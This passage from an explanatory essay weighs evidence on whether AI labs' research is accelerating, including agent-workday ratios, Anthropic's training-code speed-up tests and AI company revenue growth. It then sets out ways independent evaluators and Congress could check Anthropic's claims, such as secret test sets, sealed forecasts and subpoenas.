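In August, OpenAI's agents also ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against concluding that research became three times as fast, because the figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Ten agents that spend a day failing at the same bug add at least ten days to the total. Spending is slightly better evidence, since someone has to think the help is worth the money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. But OpenAI supplies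 its own models, so its real cost may be well below what customers would pay.

OpenAI doesn't present these numbers as a measure of overall progress. Its November update also includes its own version of the ECI, which is the only output it tracks there that measures the models themselves. The others are lines of code and numbers of experiments.

One Anthropic test series avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving each new model the same assignment of making some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is good evidence that models improved a lot at one kind of engineering. It doesn't mean Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast, because its engineers had presumably already made the easy improvements to those.

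Outsiders can also look at revenue, which auditors check once a company has sold shares to the public. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This total can accelerate without any company growing faster. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if a company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold every year and one with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

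### Access that would let outsiders decide

Evaluators would need evidence other than Anthropic's own scores to check whether its models really are improving faster. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and only a few scores link it to the public index. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate it. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

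An evaluator could write a new set of tests, keep them secret, and run every Claude model since early 2024 on them in the same week, including those that Anthropic never released. Nobody could have trained on the questions, and all the models would be scored on one scale. Plotting the scores against the dates when staff first got each model would show whether the rate of improvement had changed. Anthropic would reveal almost nothing about how it trains its models, so it would have little reason to redact the results. Some of the tests would need to be hard even for the newest models, and Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

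The cause is much harder to check because the evidence is largely trade secrets. Evaluators could still publish more about how much the evidence they can't show affects their conclusions. METR could give two estimates of AI's share of the acceleration, one from the public evidence alone and one from everything it saw. If the first were 50% and the second 80%, readers would know that the hidden evidence had raised the estimate substantially. If both were 80%, the redactions would matter much less.

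Anthropic could also agree in advance to release redacted figures after about a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. It could also give METR a sealed forecast of its next models' scores, which METR could publish alongside the results. The public would then learn how far to trust Anthropic's next forecast.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would help most if they worked separately at first. METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine their evidence, so a second group could honestly reach a different answer from the same data. Three teams that independently estimated AI's share at 75%, 80% and 85% would be far more convincing than one team that estimated 80%. If they instead estimated 20%, 50% and 80%, the public would learn that even complete access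 doesn't yet settle the question.

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should ask for the full report. A subpoena would end Anthropic's sole control over who can see the evidence. Congress would still have to protect the technical secrets and find people able to interpret them. Many of those people already work for AI companies or for the few organisations that evaluate them.
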